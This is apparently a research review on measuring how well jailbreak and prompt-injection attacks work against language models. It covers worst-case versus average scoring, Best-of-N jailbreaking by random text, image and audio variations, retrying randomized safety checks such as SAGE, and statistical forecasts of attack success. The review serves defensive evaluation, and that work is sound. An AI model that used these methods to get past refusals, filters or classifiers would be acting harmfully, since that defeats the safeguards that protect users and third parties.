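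One advantage of averages is that they are less sensitive to luck than worst-case scores. The highest of several noisy results is usually too high. If six attacks each had a true success rate of 5%, and testers ran each on 40 cases independently, the highest measured rate would on average be almost 10%. Testers can correct for this by rerunning the most successful attack on new cases.

An average that is stable for one list of attacks may still change if the list changes, as PIGuard's reversal shows. Luo and Han cite two comparisons, one with 19 attacks and nine defenses, in which no defense was best against every attack. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that work on the user's input, every defense for single-message attacks made at least one situation worse. An average doesn't show such cases. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, describes a benchmark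 that tested 16 image classifiers against 180 attacks and found that average performance improved while worst-case performance was below random guessing.

### Objections to the worst case

The worst tested rate is a better score than the average when someone is trying to break in, because the attacker chooses the technique. The objections to using it are mostly practical.

A worst-case score that reaches 100% for nearly every defense can't show which defense is better. In the 2025 competition, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning when it was protected by MELON, a defense that relies on a hidden check, compared with 11.1% without MELON. At least one person still got through, so both systems get the same worst-case score, although MELON seems to have made success much rarer.

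Fixed tests can also saturate, but at 0% rather than 100%. Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini with no defense and with seven different ones, and the attack failed every time. Their adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases across the same eight configurations, so only the supposedly saturated measure showed any difference between them. Where adaptive attacks reach 100% against every defense, testers can report how much effort each success took. A tie at 100% is sometimes the correct result, because none of the defenses can stop a capable attacker.

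The objection that a worst-case score depends on the tester's skill is harder to answer. Nasr and colleagues found PIGuard the most resistant of four filters, while He and colleagues found it the weakest of seven defenses. The two groups used different attacks and models, and neither can claim to have found the true worst case. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), which used Gemini 4 Argon as its strongest attacker, reports that the measured resistance of defended models falls as the attacking model gets stronger.

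A partial remedy is to test the attack before trusting its failure. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes that designers build a version of their defense with a known weakness and run the same attack on it. If the attack misses that weakness, it is too weak, and its failure against the real defense is little evidence of robustness. Finding the weakness doesn't prove that the attack is strong enough. Designers can also publish their systems so that outsiders can attack them, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

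A verified attack counts against a defense no matter who found it, but a low attack success rate is only as convincing as the attempt that produced it. A designer who reports a low rate should therefore also describe who attacked the system, what they knew about it and how long they tried.

The remaining objection to worst-case scoring is that one trivial success can make a defense look as bad as a catastrophic one would. Averages also count trivial and serious successes equally, but the problem is greater for the worst case because a single attack determines the score. Grading the harm from each attack and reporting the most serious result solves this. Deep and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, on which each leaked secret added 0.3 and each copied phrase added 0.05. When they combined all their defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak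 scored only 0.1, compared with 1 for the undefended model. A yes-or-no worst-case score would have marked both systems as broken, though only the undefended one leaked the secrets.

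## How much does trying again help an attacker?

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much retrying alone helps an attacker who knows nothing about a model's inner workings. They sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench up to 10,000 times, randomly changing surface features such as capitalization and spelling before every attempt. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the attack on a request stopped at the first success. The researchers then read every response GPT-4o had flagged and counted it as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

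The attack achieved 89% of the goals on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single unmodified attempt at each request had a success rate of 0.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is one request out of 159. The success rate kept rising throughout:

| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| 100 | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 63% | 30% |
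| 10,000 | 89% | 78% | 50% |

On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts account for more than half of the final successes. On Gemini 1.5 Pro they account for less than a quarter, so a test that stopped at 100 would have made that model look much safer than it was against an attacker who kept trying.

The method also works on other kinds of input. Hughes and colleagues displayed each request as text in an image and varied its font, size, color and position. With up to 7,200 attempts, they succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 33% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For speech, they varied features such as speed, pitch and background noise, and succeeded on 59% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and 71% of requests to the voice version of GPT-4o. Images were less effective than text on every model they tested, but the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro was about 10 percentage points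 higher with speech than with text.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them. The percentages are therefore out of date, but the study's questions about repetition apply to any model.

### Varying a request and repeating it

Some of the gain could come from repetition alone. To check this, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unmodified request 500 times. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 24% of the requests, about 3.5 times as many as 500 identical ones. Across the three text models they highlight, variation raised the success rate by a factor of 3.5 to 22.

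An invented example shows why variation helps. Suppose that, in a large pool of variations, one in ten works half of the time and the rest never work. An attacker who picks one variation at random and sends it ten times has about a 10% chance of success, because nine times out of ten the chosen variation never works. An attacker who picks ten different variations at random and sends each once has about a 40% chance.

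Varying the request also supplies randomness when the model has none. With the temperature at 0, repeating an unmodified request gained the attacker almost nothing on most models, but random variations still worked. Compared with a temperature of 1, the final success rate of varied text requests fell by 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop. A developer therefore can't stop this attack just by making the model's answers predictable.

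Simply repeating a request can still work if the attacker tries enough times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test of 313 unmodified harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. With that many attempts, however, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would count 63% of the requests as successful attacks even if every response were harmless.

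*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) counts new variations of a request separately from repeated samples of the same variation. In tests on five open models, the two were about equally useful at first, but repeating the same variation soon brought diminishing returns. According to the fitted model, this happens at roughly two repeats for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Most of these experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the model's internals. A smaller test that changed characters in the request instead showed the same pattern.

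When Hughes and colleagues re-sent the exact prompts that had worked, most of them usually failed. The average success rate over 100 new attempts was 30% for text, 25% for images and 15% for speech. They conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not discover reliable jailbreaks. Randomness is only part of the explanation, because a prompt that works 30% of the time is still far better than a typical attempt in these tests. The search also finds unusually good variations, though each still needs some luck to work. An attacker can reuse such a prompt, since ten more tries at a 30% success rate give a 97% chance of at least one more success.

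Best-of-N attacks need fewer attempts when attackers combine them with other techniques. Hughes and colleagues added a known jailbreak that succeeded on 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. The combination needed fewer than 300 attempts per request to reach a 74% success rate, compared with 6,000 for random variation alone.

### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that one formula fitted the growth in success well across many models and types of input:

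−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here ASR is a fraction between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The left side measures the remaining resistance. It is zero when every request has succeeded at least once, and it grows as the success rate approaches zero. At high success rates, it is close to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. For example, a success rate of 89% leaves 11% of requests that have not succeeded and gives a value of 0.12.

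The constant b determines how quickly this resistance falls with further attempts. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the left side by 10^(−b). At N = 1 the right side equals a, so the formula gives a single-attempt success rate of e^(−a). A larger a therefore means a more resistant model.

The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 and 10,000 attempts give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces resistance to a little over half its previous value. These values predict a success rate of 63% at 1,000 attempts, which matches the table. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, b is similar, at about 0.25, but a is about 6.9, so the curve predicts that an attacker needs nearly 4,000 attempts to reach the 41% that 100 attempts achieved on Claude. Hughes and colleagues also found that b was similar for many models, while a varied a great deal.

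Hughes and colleagues estimated the constant a by fitting a curve without the first five data points, so it is not a measured single-attempt rate. For Claude, it implies a rate of 4%, well above the 0.6% for unmodified requests.

The success rate grows much more slowly than the formula for a single goal, 1 − (1 − p)^N. If all 159 requests had been equally difficult, a success rate of 41% at 100 attempts would have become 99.5% at 1,000. The actual rate was 63%, because the easy requests succeeded early and the remaining ones were hard. Hughes and colleagues used the curve to forecast success at larger budgets, but Biroli disputes that b stays constant as N grows.

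### Estimating ASR@N from stored attempts

Testers don't need a separate experiment for every value of N. If they have stored M attempts at a goal, of which k succeeded, they can estimate the chance of at least one success in N attempts, for any N up to M:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from the M stored ones. C(M − k, N) is the number of those choices that contain only failures, and it is zero when there are fewer than N failures. The fraction is the chance that N stored attempts chosen at random include no success. Averaging the formula's result over all goals gives ASR@N. *Depth, Not Breadth* and Biroli use this formula.

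The invented example from the start of the report had four goals with five attempts each, and the goals had 0, 1, 1 and 3 successes. To estimate ASR@2, note that there are C(5, 2) = 10 ways to choose two attempts from five:

| Goal | Successes (k) | Pairs with no success | Chance of success in 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| B | 1 | 6 | 40% |
| C | 1 | 6 | 40% |
| D | 3 | 1 | 90% |

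The average is 42.5%, between the 25% for one attempt and the 75% for five. This estimate is more reliable than one based only on the first two attempts at each goal, because it uses all the data and doesn't depend on the order of the attempts. It is also better than putting k/M into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, which would give 36% for goals B and C and is too low on average.

A goal with no successes gets an estimate of zero at every N, which can be misleading. After 100 straight failures, the success probability could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

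The formula also requires testers to fix M in advance and keep going after the first success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the testers stop at the first success. If it comes on attempt 20, they estimate ASR@1 at 1 in 20, or 5%. Over many such tests the estimates average 4.7%, nearly five times the true value, because early successes raise the average more than late ones lower it.

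Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success and estimated the results for smaller budgets by resampling these shortened records. Their rates for fewer than 10,000 attempts are therefore probably somewhat too high, and the fitted curve has the same problem. The final rates, such as 89% and 78%, are direct counts, so they are not affected.

### When attackers can retry the safety check

A defense can block nearly every attempt and still let an attacker achieve many goals by trying repeatedly. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench goals on several open models with different defenses. The attack encoded each request in a fixed form and sent it repeatedly. One defense, SAGE, adds instructions to the request telling the model to judge whether it is harmful before answering. Another, LlamaGuard-3-8B, is a separate classifier that screens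 requests before they reach the model.

On Gemma 2 9B, the two defenses compared as follows:

| Defense | Single attempts stopped | Harmful responses in 10,000 attempts | Goals lost within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | about 23 | 12 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 95.6% | about 444 | 10 of 100 |

Single attempts were about 19 times more likely to succeed against LlamaGuard-3 than against SAGE, but LlamaGuard-3 lost only ten goals, compared with SAGE's twelve. LlamaGuard-3 failed 444 times, about 44 times per lost goal, while SAGE failed 23 times, about twice per lost goal, so the extra successes against LlamaGuard-3 came on goals it had already lost.

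Zhang and colleagues point out that the difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defense is better at 100 attempts. When they repeated an earlier SAGE test on Gemma with a different random seed and different hardware, the number of lost goals fell from 15 to 8. Many of the losses were also mild. In the earlier test, only one of the 15 lost goals yielded specific, usable help. But SAGE has a clear advantage against less persistent attackers. With ten attempts per goal, its 23 failures mean it would lose at most 2.3 goals on average, while LlamaGuard-3 would lose at least 4.4.

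The "stopped" column counts every attempt that produced no harmful response, whatever the reason. LlamaGuard-3 itself blocked 92.5% of attempts, and Gemma refused about another 3%. SAGE has no separate filter, so every refusal came from Gemma.

An attacker can retry SAGE's verdict because the model makes its safety judgment in the same randomized response as its answer, so each attempt produces a new judgment. If the model recognizes a certain request as harmful 98% of the time, there is an 87% chance that it will misjudge the request at least once in 100 attempts. A fixed screen gives the same verdict each time it sees the same text. LlamaGuard-3 came close to this in tests with Llama 3.1 8B, where it let through all 100 attempts for ten of the encoded goals, none for 86, and some for four.

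To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues lowered the model's temperature from 1 to 0, which removes most of the randomness from both the answer and SAGE's verdict. For comparison, they ran the same test with no defense and with SelfDefend, which asks a separate model for its verdict and always keeps that model's temperature at 0. The table gives the number of goals lost within 100 attempts, before and after the change:

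| Model | No defense | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

On the three smaller models, SAGE's losses fell by a much larger proportion than SelfDefend's. On the 70B model, the difference was in the same direction but could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step with a fixed verdict. They did not measure how much delay and computing this would add, or how many more harmless requests it would refuse.

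A fixed verdict protects only against repetition of the same text, because an attacker who changes the request gets a new verdict. On Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaGuard-3 lost 13 goals when the encoded request stayed the same and 57 when its wording varied between attempts. SAGE lost 67 and 74 goals in the same two conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SAGE was much stronger when the attacker randomly changed characters in unencoded requests, where it lost 3 goals and LlamaGuard-3 lost 16. The ranking of these defenses therefore depends on what the attacker varies as well as on the number of attempts.

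SemanticSmooth, another defense in the study, rewords each request five times and takes a vote on the responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of single attempts from 50% to 33%, but repeated attempts nearly erased this improvement. The number of goals attackers achieved within 100 attempts fell only from 95 to 93, even though Zhang and colleagues had given the defense an unrealistic advantage by showing its judge the original, unencoded requests.

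Model rankings can change in the same way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that sampling each prompt more times systematically changed how models ranked on safety, and that many prompts that looked safe when sampled only a few times failed intermittently when sampled more.

### When 100 attempts are really one

The rule that attempts must differ is easy to break by accident, as Zhang and colleagues found in some of their own early results. Their encoding turned each request into exactly one text, and they had set the model's temperature to 0 with a fixed random seed. The 100 attempts at each goal were therefore the same attempt repeated, varying only because of tiny numerical differences in the system running the model. Calling the result ASR@100 would have been wrong because the attacker had not really searched.

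They found the error by counting how many different prompts they had sent. They could not have noticed it by reading individual responses, because each was a genuine answer from the model. They then raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

They now recommend a check that uses the stored responses. For each goal, testers count the distinct responses among its N attempts, then divide the median count across goals by N. A result near 1 means the attempts produced different responses, while a result near 1/N means they were effectively copies. In the corrected main experiments, the figure was between 0.97 and 1.

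A low figure can have a harmless cause. A filter may return the same refusal every time it blocks an attack, and a model that refuses consistently may use nearly identical words. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a low figure as a warning that testers should investigate before rejecting a result.

A high figure doesn't prove that the attempts explored different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues compared random character changes with rewordings, each with a median of 100 different texts per goal. A screen built on the classifier WildGuard let through at least one attempt for 93 goals with character changes and 67 with rewordings. With LlamaGuard-3, the counts were 53 for character changes and 86 for rewordings. The classifiers were sensitive to different features of the text, so the same 100 texts can give an attacker far fewer useful chances against one classifier than against another.

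### Best-of-N on newer models

The most detailed best-of-N experiments of 2026 used open models much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues leave commercial models to future work, and Biroli says that testing them would have been too expensive and violated the companies' terms of service. Apart from developers' own multi-attempt tests, the evidence on newer commercial models comes from experiments that differ from the original study in important ways.

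Luo and Han tested an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Single attempts succeeded 12% of the time, but the attack achieved 44% of its goals when it could retry up to the query limit. For GPT-4o the figures were 5% and 9%, so the benefit of retrying varied widely between models.

*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that its attack succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts against GPT-5.4, but worked at least once for three of five harmful requests. It never succeeded against six other versions of GPT-5. With only five requests tested, the true share of harmful requests that would succeed at least once against GPT-5.4 could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The attempts also included several versions of the attack and repeats of each, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of trying again.

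The largest test, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), covers three Anthropic models. It applied six fixed ways of disguising text to 7,826 harmful requests, making about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Of these attempts, 0.17% succeeded on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Even if every success was on a different request, the six attempts together broke at most about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. These are strong results against simple disguises, but six attempts per request are far fewer than the thousands in a best-of-N attack.

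Franco also used an attack that rewrites its request in response to the model's refusals. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% of those to Fable 5 and 8.8% of those to the later Fable 5.1. The attack had at most three steps, and on both Fable models slightly more than half of the successes came at the first. Franco takes this as a sign that further steps bring diminishing returns. The Best-of-N study also found diminishing returns, but its success rates still rose substantially between 100 and 10,000 attempts. Three steps are too few to rule out a similar rise for Franco's attack.

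*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a random search for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable to many. A universal jailbreak is harder to find than a best-of-N success because best-of-N can use a different variation to break each request.

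## Can success at thousands of attempts be predicted from a hundred?

Testing the 159 HarmBench requests from the original Best-of-N study at 1,000 attempts each requires 159,000 responses and as many verdicts from a judge. To avoid this work, testers would like to make about 100 attempts per goal and calculate how many goals a more persistent attacker would achieve. They can't do this from the success rate alone, because two systems with the same rate can respond very differently to further attempts.

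### Unequal difficulty

Three hypothetical systems each have an ASR@1 of 1%. In System A, each attempt on any goal has a success probability p of 1%. In System B, p is 2% for half of the goals and 0% for the other half. In System C, p is 100% for 1% of the goals and 0% for the rest.

| | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| System B | 1% | 43% | 50% |
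| System C | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The differences come entirely from how p varies between goals. For a given average p, variation helps the defender against a persistent attacker, because more of the successful attempts are on goals the attacker has already achieved.

After N attempts at each goal, an attacker has usually achieved the goals whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/N and failed at those with p well below it. The increase in goals achieved between 100 and 10,000 attempts therefore depends mainly on goals with p between about 1% and 0.01%. A test with 100 attempts per goal gives little information about these goals, since most of them will have one success or none.

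The naive forecast puts each goal's observed success rate, p, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of attempts. It tends to be too low because it predicts zero chance of success for every goal that had no successes in the test, however large N is.

### The SABER model

Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. Their model, SABER, uses the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

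p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The constant α controls how many goals have a p close to 0, and β controls how many have a p close to 1. When α is below 1, many goals are very hard to break.

A goal survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the expected share of unbroken goals:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function, the constant that makes the density's total equal 1. The formula is simple because multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only adds N to the exponent of (1 − p). When N is large, the ratio is close to

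1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β but not on N. If α and β are both 1, for example, all values of p are equally common, and the unbroken share is exactly 1/(N + 1).

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unbroken share by the same factor, 10^α. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* explains the pattern more generally. The chance that a single goal survives falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over goals falls as a power law if enough goals have a very small chance p of being broken on each attempt. At high success rates, SABER's power law matches the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their data, with α corresponding to their constant b.

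To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues find the values that best explain the number of successes at each goal. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts then counts as evidence of a small p, not as proof that p is zero. Their preferred forecast starts from the measured rate at n attempts and uses α to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

This is called the anchored estimate. Suppose ASR@100 is 30% and α is 0.3. For 1,000 attempts, (100/1,000)^0.3 is about 0.50, so the unbroken share falls from 70% to 35%, and the forecast is 65%. An α of 0.2 would give a forecast of 56%, and 0.4 would give 72%.

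The anchored estimate relies on the large-N approximation, which can be poor for a well-defended system. In the example, the exact Beta formula gives 61% instead of 65%. If ASR@100 were 3%, with the same α, the anchored estimate for 1,000 attempts would be 51%, while the exact formula would give 20%. The 51% is impossible under the model's assumptions, because ASR@1,000 can't exceed 1,000 times ASR@1, which is about 32% here. Feng and colleagues provide a correction, which is needed whenever β is not small compared with n.

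Testers can also turn the formula around to ask how many attempts an attacker needs for a given success rate. These answers are much less certain. In the first example, the anchored formula implies that reaching 95% takes about 660,000 attempts per goal if α is 0.3 but only 73,000 if α is 0.4. (The paper's discussion of this calculation has the effect of α the wrong way round. A larger α means that risk grows faster.)

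### How accurate were the forecasts?

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two models and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. The attacks were random text changes, a model trained to write text that is added to the request (ADV-LLM), and a model trained to rewrite the request (Jailbreak-R1). For each combination they made 10,000 attempts per request, so that they knew the true ASR@1,000. They then predicted it from 100 randomly chosen attempts per request. The judges were a trained classifier and a language model. With the classifier, the more lenient of the two, the results were:

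| Attack | Model | Measured ASR@1,000 | Naive forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75% | 63% | 74% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 93% | 77% | 89% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 81% | 96% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 87% | 96% |

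SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecast. The twelve errors in the paper's results table average 1.66, as the abstract states, though the introduction gives 1.25.

Nine of the twelve SABER forecasts were too low, which makes a system look safer than it is, and two were too high. The largest error was 6 points, for random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini with the language-model judge. The test also covered only easy targets. Neither model had an added defense, and the measured ASR@1,000 was above 70% in every combination, so the results don't show whether SABER works on a system that withstands most attacks.

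Predictions were also less accurate with fewer goals, with the average error rising from 1.7 points for 159 goals to 2.1 for 80 and 2.9 for 40. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals. Spreading attempts this thinly relies on the Beta assumption, since ten attempts per goal reveal little about the hardest goals.

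SABER also explains why the better attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had a higher ASR@1 than random text changes, but random changes overtook it by 15 attempts. The fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random changes. ADV-LLM's α was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for random changes. ADV-LLM succeeded easily on some goals but almost never on many others, so further attempts helped it less.

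### Disputes about the hardest goals

Feng and colleagues checked the Beta assumption statistically, and nine of the twelve combinations passed. But a distribution can fit 100 attempts well and still be wrong about goals that almost never break. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that with n attempts per goal, testers can learn only n summary quantities (moments) of the distribution of p. Unless testers assume a shape for that distribution, even an unlimited number of goals would only partly determine the success rate beyond n attempts.

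Suppose that 100 attempts at each of 100 goals leave 70 goals unbroken. If those 70 are unbreakable, the success rate will stay at 30% no matter how many more attempts are made. If each attempt at them has a 0.01% chance of succeeding, the success rate will reach about 74% at 10,000 attempts per goal. The test can't reliably distinguish these cases, because even in the second case, all 7,000 attempts at those goals would fail about half of the time.

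Biroli rejects the fixed power law and instead adapts the physics of particles escaping from traps. Each request has a baseline barrier to a harmful answer, each variation of the request adds a random barrier, and a higher total barrier makes success less likely. Five numbers describe a language model: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of requests' susceptibility to variation, and the correlation between baseline barrier and susceptibility.

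In this trap model, the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard goals are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unbroken share by a larger factor than the last. The exponent, which SABER treats as constant at large N, keeps rising slowly.

Biroli fitted both models to data from up to 100 variations per request and compared their forecasts with a separate run of 10,000 attempts. On two small Qwen2.5 models, the trap model's forecasts of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. The trap model also did better with a stricter judge and on requests left out of the fit.

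This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that 100 attempts are enough. The trap model's fit used 300 responses to each of 100 variations, or 30,000 responses per request, which is three times the number of attempts it was predicting. Biroli also reports that the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. SABER also predicts some rise, because its power law holds only at large N, but the exponent showed no sign of leveling off, which is evidence against SABER.

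Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. They compared plain requests with requests to which an attack had added text. Without the added text, the unbroken share fell as a power law. With it, the share on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B eventually fell exponentially:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

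The constant μ depends on how safe the safest requests are. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If every request has at least some minimum chance of a harmful answer, μ is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. On a stronger commercial model, the power law persisted even under attack.

Biroli argues that an exponential stage can result from testing a limited number of goals. Once attackers have broken nearly all the goals on a finite list, the average depends only on the hardest one, and a single goal's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially. When he took random subsets of his requests, the exponential stage began later in larger subsets, as expected if he is right. A stronger attack would also make the stage begin earlier, because it raises p for the hardest goal, so the results of Halder and colleagues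 fit this explanation too.

Judge errors can have the same effect. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless response in 1,000 as a success, every goal appears to have a p of at least 0.1%. On one model in Biroli's data, the exponential stage began at about 100 attempts with a lenient judge but did not begin within 10,000 attempts with a stricter one. A human check found that only 14% of the lenient judge's positive verdicts were correct.

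A third possibility is that some goals can't be broken at all by a given attack. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of SABER for this case, in which a share π of goals has a p of exactly zero and the success rate levels off at 1 − π. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues tried a version of it on their attack against SAGE, the defense that asks a model to check requests before answering:

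| Model | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The forecasts for 1,000 attempts can't be right, because they are lower than the rates the attack had already reached at 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. They explain that the attack achieved some goals on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta distribution can't describe both groups. They used a simpler fitting method than Feng and colleagues and did not anchor the forecast to the measured rate. Anchoring would have corrected the forecast's starting point but not its shape.

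The four accounts differ in what they assume about the hardest goals:

| Account | Hardest goals | Unbroken share at large N |
|---|---|---|
| SABER | Many have a p close to zero | Falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase |
| Trap model | Fewer have a p close to zero | Falls by a growing factor with each tenfold increase |
| Exponential crossover | All have a p above some minimum | Eventually falls exponentially |
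| Mass at zero | Some have a p of exactly zero | Levels off above zero |

To tell these possibilities apart, testers need to make thousands of further attempts at many goals that are still unbroken after 100. If an exponential stage moves to a larger number of attempts when testers add goals, the limited list of goals is probably causing it. A leveling-off is harder to establish, because a success probability of zero looks the same as one too small for the test to detect. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) forecasts problem-solving success by combining a Beta model with adaptive sampling, in which testers choose which problems to attempt again as results come in. Attack testers could use the same approach to concentrate their attempts on the hardest goals.

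In the original Best-of-N data, the unbroken share on GPT-4o fell from 51% at 100 attempts to 26% at 1,000 and 11% at 10,000, so the first tenfold increase divided it by 2.0 and the next by 2.4. The factors also rose for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.6 to 1.7) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.3 to 1.4). The trap model predicts this rise, although a Beta distribution can produce the same pattern before its power law sets in. Testers who assumed a constant factor would have forecast success rates of 87%, 77% and 45% at 10,000 attempts, where the measured rates were 89%, 78% and 50%. The choice of law therefore changed the answer by at most a few points for a tenfold extrapolation, but it matters much more when testers extrapolate a hundredfold or more.

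### Rare failures in ordinary use

A developer also needs to forecast failures across millions of different queries from ordinary users. This forecast depends on the few queries most likely to produce a harmful answer, unlike a best-of-N forecast, which depends on the goals that are hardest to break.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small sample of queries to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful behavior. They estimate each sampled query's probability p of producing the behavior, take the ten highest values, and measure how quickly p rises as queries become rarer. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that −log p for the worst query should fall as a power law in the number of queries.

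For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a p of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the harmful behavior about 1.7% of the time.

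Jones and colleagues tested this with automatically generated requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample. The simpler method did worse because typical queries are poor predictors of extreme ones.

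Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete responses and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

A system with a low worst-query probability can still be unsafe at scale, because small risks add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk and found that it can be high even when no individual query is likely to cause harm.

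All these forecasts require estimates of very small probabilities. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 500 ordinary samples will contain none 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) solve this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

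Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Then 1,000 samples will contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 samples gives an estimated harmful answer rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. In practice the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed commercial models.

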